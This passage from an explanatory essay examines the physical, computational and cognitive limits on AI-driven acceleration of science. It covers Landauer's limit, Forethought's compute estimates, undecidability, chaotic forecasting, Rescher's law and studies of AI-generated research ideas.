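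Other critics think Amodei promises too much. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken*, by a neuroscientist, cites an analysis of 41 million papers in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers, while the range of topics studied shrank by almost 5%. The essay argues that AI helps scientists succeed in a system that rewards the number of papers over real progress. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, is also skeptical, although he accepts that Co-Scientist and a similar system, Robin, did in hours the reading and analysis that normally take a team weeks or months. These objections are strong against extrapolating from today's gains but weaker against Amodei's forecast, which assumes AI that can also design and direct the experiments.

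### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Computing has physical limits of its own. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 293 kelvins, E is 2.8 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3.6 × 10^20 erasures. Cooling the computer reduces the energy needed to erase each bit, but even an ideal refrigerator uses as much energy as this saves to pump the heat out into a room-temperature environment.

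Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. A reversible computer would keep its intermediate results, copy out the answer and then run the calculation backward to clear its memory without erasing anything. It would need more memory and roughly twice as many steps, and the limit would still apply to any results that it later erased.

Signals also take time to travel. Light covers about 10 centimeters during one tick of a 3-gigahertz processor and needs about 3,000 ticks to cross a data center 300 meters wide. Adding processors lets a computer do more at once, but a calculation that needs constant communication between distant parts may not finish sooner. A message would take about 17 minutes to cross a computer spread around the Sun at Earth's distance.

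Nearly all the energy a computer uses becomes heat. In orbit, heat can leave only as radiation, and a flat panel at room temperature sheds less than 1 kilowatt per square meter, counting both sides. A one-gigawatt data center would need more than a square kilometer of such panels. On Earth, adding heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the planet absorbs would warm the climate roughly 60% as much as doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. That much heat is about 60 times present human energy use. Solar panels on the ground largely avoid this problem because they use sunlight that would mostly have become heat anyway.

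### How much room is left

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research organization calls a rough note, estimates how much further three kinds of improvement could go. It measures them in effective compute, which treats halving the computing a program needs as equivalent to doubling the number of chips. The estimates leave out human constraints such as regulation.

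| Improvement | Room for growth | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 10^12 | AI could learn far more efficiently than the human brain does |
| Chip technology | about 10^2 with current methods, 10^6 near Landauer's limit | Chips now do 10^13 operations per joule; each operation must erase about 10 bits |
| Chip production | about 10^5 on Earth, 10^14 with all the Sun's energy | AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold; solar power on Earth raises energy supply 3,000-fold |

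All three together give a factor of about 10^23 using energy on Earth and 10^32 using the whole output of the Sun.

The software estimate starts from the human brain, which performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. Forethought projected 10^29 for GPT-6, well before OpenAI released a model of that name. If an operation in the model is as useful as one in the brain, matching the brain's efficiency would save a factor of 10^5. Better data and algorithms than the brain's might multiply that saving by another 10^4 to 10^10, for a total of 10^9 to 10^15.

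The estimate for chips rests on firmer physics, but no one knows how to build a general-purpose computer that operates near Landauer's limit. With current methods, the expected gain is only about 200-fold, and Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* notes that some measures of chip performance may already have stalled. The estimate for production on Earth is physically possible but extreme, since raising energy supply 3,000-fold would take about half the sunlight the planet absorbs.

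### Limits on speed and limits on level

An experiment that takes six months limits how fast a field can advance, but not how far. In the first section's example with r = 2, the fourth doubling of capability takes 4.2 months and the fifth takes 3. If each doubling needs at least one six-month experiment, these two and all later ones take six months each. Doublings then stop getting faster, but capability still grows about a thousandfold every five years. Most limits on experiments, construction and energy supply likewise restrict the speed of progress rather than its extent, and some will loosen as people or machines build more laboratories and power stations.

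Landauer's limit and the Sun's total output cap the final level of computing power, at least for conventional computers in this solar system. Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can usefully forecast. The speed of light limits how quickly a computer can respond and, for tasks whose parts must communicate often, how large it can usefully grow.

A distant limit on how far a technology can improve is almost no guide to how fast it will improve. Forethought's limit for software, a factor of 10^12, amounts to about 40 doublings. If machines do all the research, the first doubling takes 12 months and r stays constant at 1.2, Eth and Davidson's central estimate for AI software, all 40 doublings take about nine years. If r is 0.8 instead, they take about 5,400 years.

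## Cognitive limits: search, judgement and understanding

More laboratories and computers would not make every question answerable. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can solve certain problems, whether a person or a machine applies it. Other limits may be easier to overcome. People need decades of education before they can do research, and current AI systems are poor at telling an important question from one that is merely unanswered.

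### Problems that no method always solves

A material's spectral gap is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next one up. Much of the material's behaviour near absolute zero depends on this gap. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* that no algorithm can determine for every model material whether it has a gap.

Cubitt and colleagues relied on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. They designed a family of model materials, one for each input to a computer, so that a material has a gap exactly when the computer stops on that input. A method that could always tell whether a material has a gap would therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

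The proof rules out a method that works for every material, but physicists have settled the question for several specific materials. The proof also concerns infinite grids with interactions designed to imitate a computer, whereas laboratories study finite samples.

For other problems, a computer could always find the answer, but the search would take too long to be practical. One example is finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10^16 routes. The fastest known method guaranteed to find the shortest route on any map takes roughly twice as long with each added city, so a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more cities in the same time. Most experts believe no fast general method exists, though nobody has proved it.

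Real routing problems are often much easier than the worst case. In 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points in a microchip layout and proved that it was the shortest. Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is also hard in general, even in simplified models, yet AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well. Evolution has favored proteins that fold reliably, and AlphaFold 2 only needs to work on those.

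### Ten times the precision, about four more days

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless. If errors always doubled in the same time, measuring the starting conditions ten times more precisely would extend the useful forecast by log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doubling times. With a doubling time of 1.2 days, that is about 4 days.

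In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues used detailed global weather models to compare forecasts that began with today's measurement errors with ones that began with errors one tenth as large. Useful forecasts now reach about 10 days ahead, up from 7 days three decades earlier. Starting with the smaller errors added 3 to 5 days.

A second tenfold gain would help much less, because the smallest errors grow fastest. Zhang and colleagues fitted their results with the formula

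dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the squared error as a share of its maximum, so ten times the precision makes it 100 times smaller. The constant a is the growth rate of existing errors, and b represents the errors that small-scale processes such as thunderstorms add even to a nearly perfect start. Suppose ε starts at 0.01, a is 0.575 per day and b is a/1000. The first tenfold gain in precision then extends the forecast by about 4 days, the second by about 4 hours and the third by less than 3 minutes. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) shows more generally that if the growth rate of errors rises steeply enough as they get smaller, the forecast horizon is finite, however good the measurements.

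Recent work makes the usual two-week limit on weather forecasts less certain. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to rerun forecasts for 2020. They adjusted each forecast's starting conditions until the forecast matched the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86%, and some skill remained at 33 days.

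But they could find these starting conditions only because they already knew the outcome. When they put the same conditions into a different model, the error fell by at most 21%, so many of the adjustments probably compensated for faults in GraphCast. The version they used also works on a coarse grid, which leaves out the small storms whose errors grow fastest. The experiment shows that much better starting conditions exist for this model, but not that a forecaster could find them in time.

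None of these limits implies that useful discovery will soon end. They rule out a method that works in every case, a guaranteed best answer to every large problem, and detailed forecasts of the distant future, but science has always managed without these. In *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, Duraisamy (2025) adds that science succeeds in pockets where nature is regular enough to predict, and that researchers have to find those pockets by experiment. He also argues that human judgment will always be necessary, partly because experimental results are ambiguous. This argument is less convincing, because people face the same ambiguity and have no proven way around the limits on algorithms.

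### The logarithm of effort

Even if discovery never ends, important findings could become steadily more expensive. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that their number grows only with the logarithm of effort. As Owen Cotton-Barratt explains, Rescher began with the observation that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources spent on science grow exponentially. Both can be true if

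number of first-rate findings = c × log₂(total effort)

where c is the number of findings that each doubling of effort brings. If c is 10, the next ten findings take as much effort as all earlier ones together.

*Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science* (Rescher, 1996) describes science as the exploration of ranges of temperature, pressure and field strength. Scientists explore the nearby conditions first, and each step further out takes more powerful equipment. In case studies of nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, findings mostly grew with the logarithm of effort. In a field's early years, however, they grew more like the square root of effort, so four times the effort brought twice as many findings.

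The weak point of Rescher's law is how first-rate findings are counted, because people decide which findings qualify and may judge each one against others of its time. If historians remember about ten great discoveries per decade however many scientists are at work, the counts will follow Rescher's law whenever effort grows exponentially.

The main counter-argument is that new ideas come from combining old ones, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, and 200 make 19,900. If combinations can include any number of ideas, each new idea doubles the number of possible combinations. In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman concluded that the ability to process ideas would then limit growth, because there would always be more combinations than anyone could try.

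Charles Jones, the economist who studies weak links, later showed how the two arguments fit together. If extremely good combinations are rare enough, the best one found improves only with the logarithm of the number tested, as in Rescher's law. But n ideas have 2^n combinations, and the logarithm of 2^n is proportional to n. Each new idea would therefore bring the same improvement if someone could search all the combinations. Forty ideas already have about a trillion combinations, so this requires a quick way to recognize the promising ones.

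One could test the two views by holding yearly research effort constant. Rescher's law predicts that first-rate findings would become rarer, with years 101 to 200 producing only as many as years 51 to 100. If recombination is strong and researchers can choose well among the combinations, findings should come at the same rate or faster. An automated laboratory could run a shorter version of the test on a fixed monthly budget, with the standard for success set in advance. Comparing it with a second laboratory that is barred from building on its own findings would show how much recombination contributes.

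Rescher's law also leaves open whether automated science would speed up, because it gives the number of findings but not how much each one helps. Suppose that machines do all the research and each doubling of total effort (E) brings one first-rate finding. If every finding adds the same amount to research capability (C), and capability first doubles in 12 months, the second doubling takes about 35 months and the third about 27 years. If every finding instead doubles capability, then C = E^r with r = 1, and each doubling takes 12 months. If every finding quadruples capability, r is 2 and each doubling takes less time than the last.

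### Longer training and larger teams

As knowledge accumulates, new researchers have more to learn before they can add to it. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge. If this burden is real, inventors should start later, specialize more and work in larger teams, and he found all of these trends in American patents. Each decade, the age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years and the number of inventors per patent by about 17%.

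In a separate study, he estimated that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors began active research at about age 23 at the start of the twentieth century and at about 31 at its end. For someone who works until 65, this shortens a career by about a fifth, from 42 years to 34.

Each trend could have other causes. Expensive equipment and easier communication also favor large teams, and competition for jobs may keep people in training longer. But the burden of knowledge explains all the trends at once, and would help explain why research productivity has fallen.

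AI models avoid much of this burden. Developers train a model in months, and every copy starts with everything the original learned. One model can also cover many fields, which reduces the need for a team of specialists. However, publications omit many failed experiments and much of what researchers know, such as how to recognize an unhealthy cell culture. A model may also fail to connect a problem in one field with its solution in another, even if its training data included both. If people must check the models' discoveries, they will have to learn the background first, so the burden could return.

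### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* (2026), Hector Zenil warns of "alien science", in which discoveries work but people struggle to understand them. Chess is a good test of how serious this problem is, because programs have been stronger than people for decades.

AlphaZero rediscovered many human chess ideas without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could predict many standard chess concepts, such as whether a player can capture the queen, from activity inside its network. The match was incomplete, however. As AlphaZero improved, its representation of threats first became more like that of the chess engine Stockfish, then less like it.

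Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people did not already have. They defined a concept as a pattern of activity in the network that distinguishes the line of play AlphaZero prefers from lines it rejects. They then filtered the candidates in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the full program's move in a concept's example positions. They trained it on some examples and tested it on others. This requirement eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
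- **Novelty.** They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games did. This eliminated another 27.1% of those remaining.

About 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of them. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

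| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. If teaching had no effect and each change were equally likely to go either way, there would be about a 5% chance that at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements. The study had no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. They call the study a proof of concept.

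The results are moderately encouraging, since experts can learn some of the machine knowledge they lack from a few examples. But the players had exceptional talent, and the researchers had selected the concepts for being teachable. The 97.6% doesn't measure what people can't understand, because many rejected candidates may have been familiar or of little use. A player may also find AlphaZero's move without understanding it, and even the researchers could describe the concepts only roughly in words.

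### When human checking sets the pace

People can use a discovery without understanding it if they can test the result. Surgeons have used general anesthetics such as ether since the 1840s, although scientists still can't fully explain how these drugs cause unconsciousness. Understanding matters more when people use a discovery in untested conditions, because a theory may show where the discovery would fail.

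Human checking limits the pace of research when results arrive faster than people can review them. Suppose an expert needs 50 hours to check one mathematical manuscript. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 would take about 36,000 hours, or 20 years of full-time work for one person. Twenty experts could finish in a year, but a model might produce the next batch in weeks. If Lean has already checked the proofs and the expert spends only two hours per manuscript confirming that each statement means what it should, the batch would take one person less than a year.

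Most science has no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs by computer. A person who wants to follow a long chain of machine discoveries may have to learn every step. A laboratory that tests only the last step can go faster but may miss a mistake that matters later. Zenil and colleagues recommend "graded autonomy", in which machines run the loop at full speed but stay tied to human priorities and to mechanisms that people can verify. This is sensible where errors are dangerous, but it would slow research in any field where verification takes longer than discovery.

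### Questions without a score

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but the value of a scientific question may not be clear for decades. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. A system rewarded for citations would have learned to avoid such work. Faster rewards, such as reviewers' opinions, are unreliable.

The best direct evidence comes from two experiments in computer science. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had experts compare research ideas without knowing whether a language model or another expert had written them. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel. In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out one of the ideas, and reviewers then judged the results. Scores for the model's ideas fell much further than scores for the human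 ideas, so the model's ideas no longer ranked higher.

Both human reviewers and machines can therefore overrate an idea. In the first study, reviewers agreed on which ideas were good only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best AI judge agreed with them about 53% of the time. A system trained on such judgments would learn mostly noise. The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may choose better, but papers written by agents still show failures of judgment. Carrying out more ideas would provide better training data, but each idea would require over 100 hours of expert work, or the cost of having agents do the same work reliably.

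### A thousand laboratories with the same adviser

If many laboratories ask the same model what to study, they may get similar answers. Si, Yang and Hashimoto had their model generate 4,000 ideas on each topic, and only about 200 were distinct. If a thousand laboratories chose from 200 ideas, an average of five would work on each. Some repetition helps catch errors, but it leaves fewer laboratories to study other ideas.

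The largest study of actual research, the analysis of 41 million papers mentioned in the previous section, linked AI to a range of topics almost 5% narrower. It also found that scientists building on the same AI-assisted work engaged with one another's papers 22% less. Most of the AI there was older machine learning, so shared chatbots can't be the main cause. More likely, scientists with AI tools move to topics that already have plenty of data. Some of the difference may also come from the kinds of topics that attract AI users, because the study compares scientists who chose to use AI with those who did not.

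Automation does not have to narrow a search. McGrath and colleagues compared AlphaZero's openings during training with the history of human chess and found that AlphaZero tried a greater variety of moves. AlphaZero started from random play, however, whereas language models start from the same human texts. To keep a search broad, laboratories could use different models or set aside part of their budget for ideas that no model recommends.
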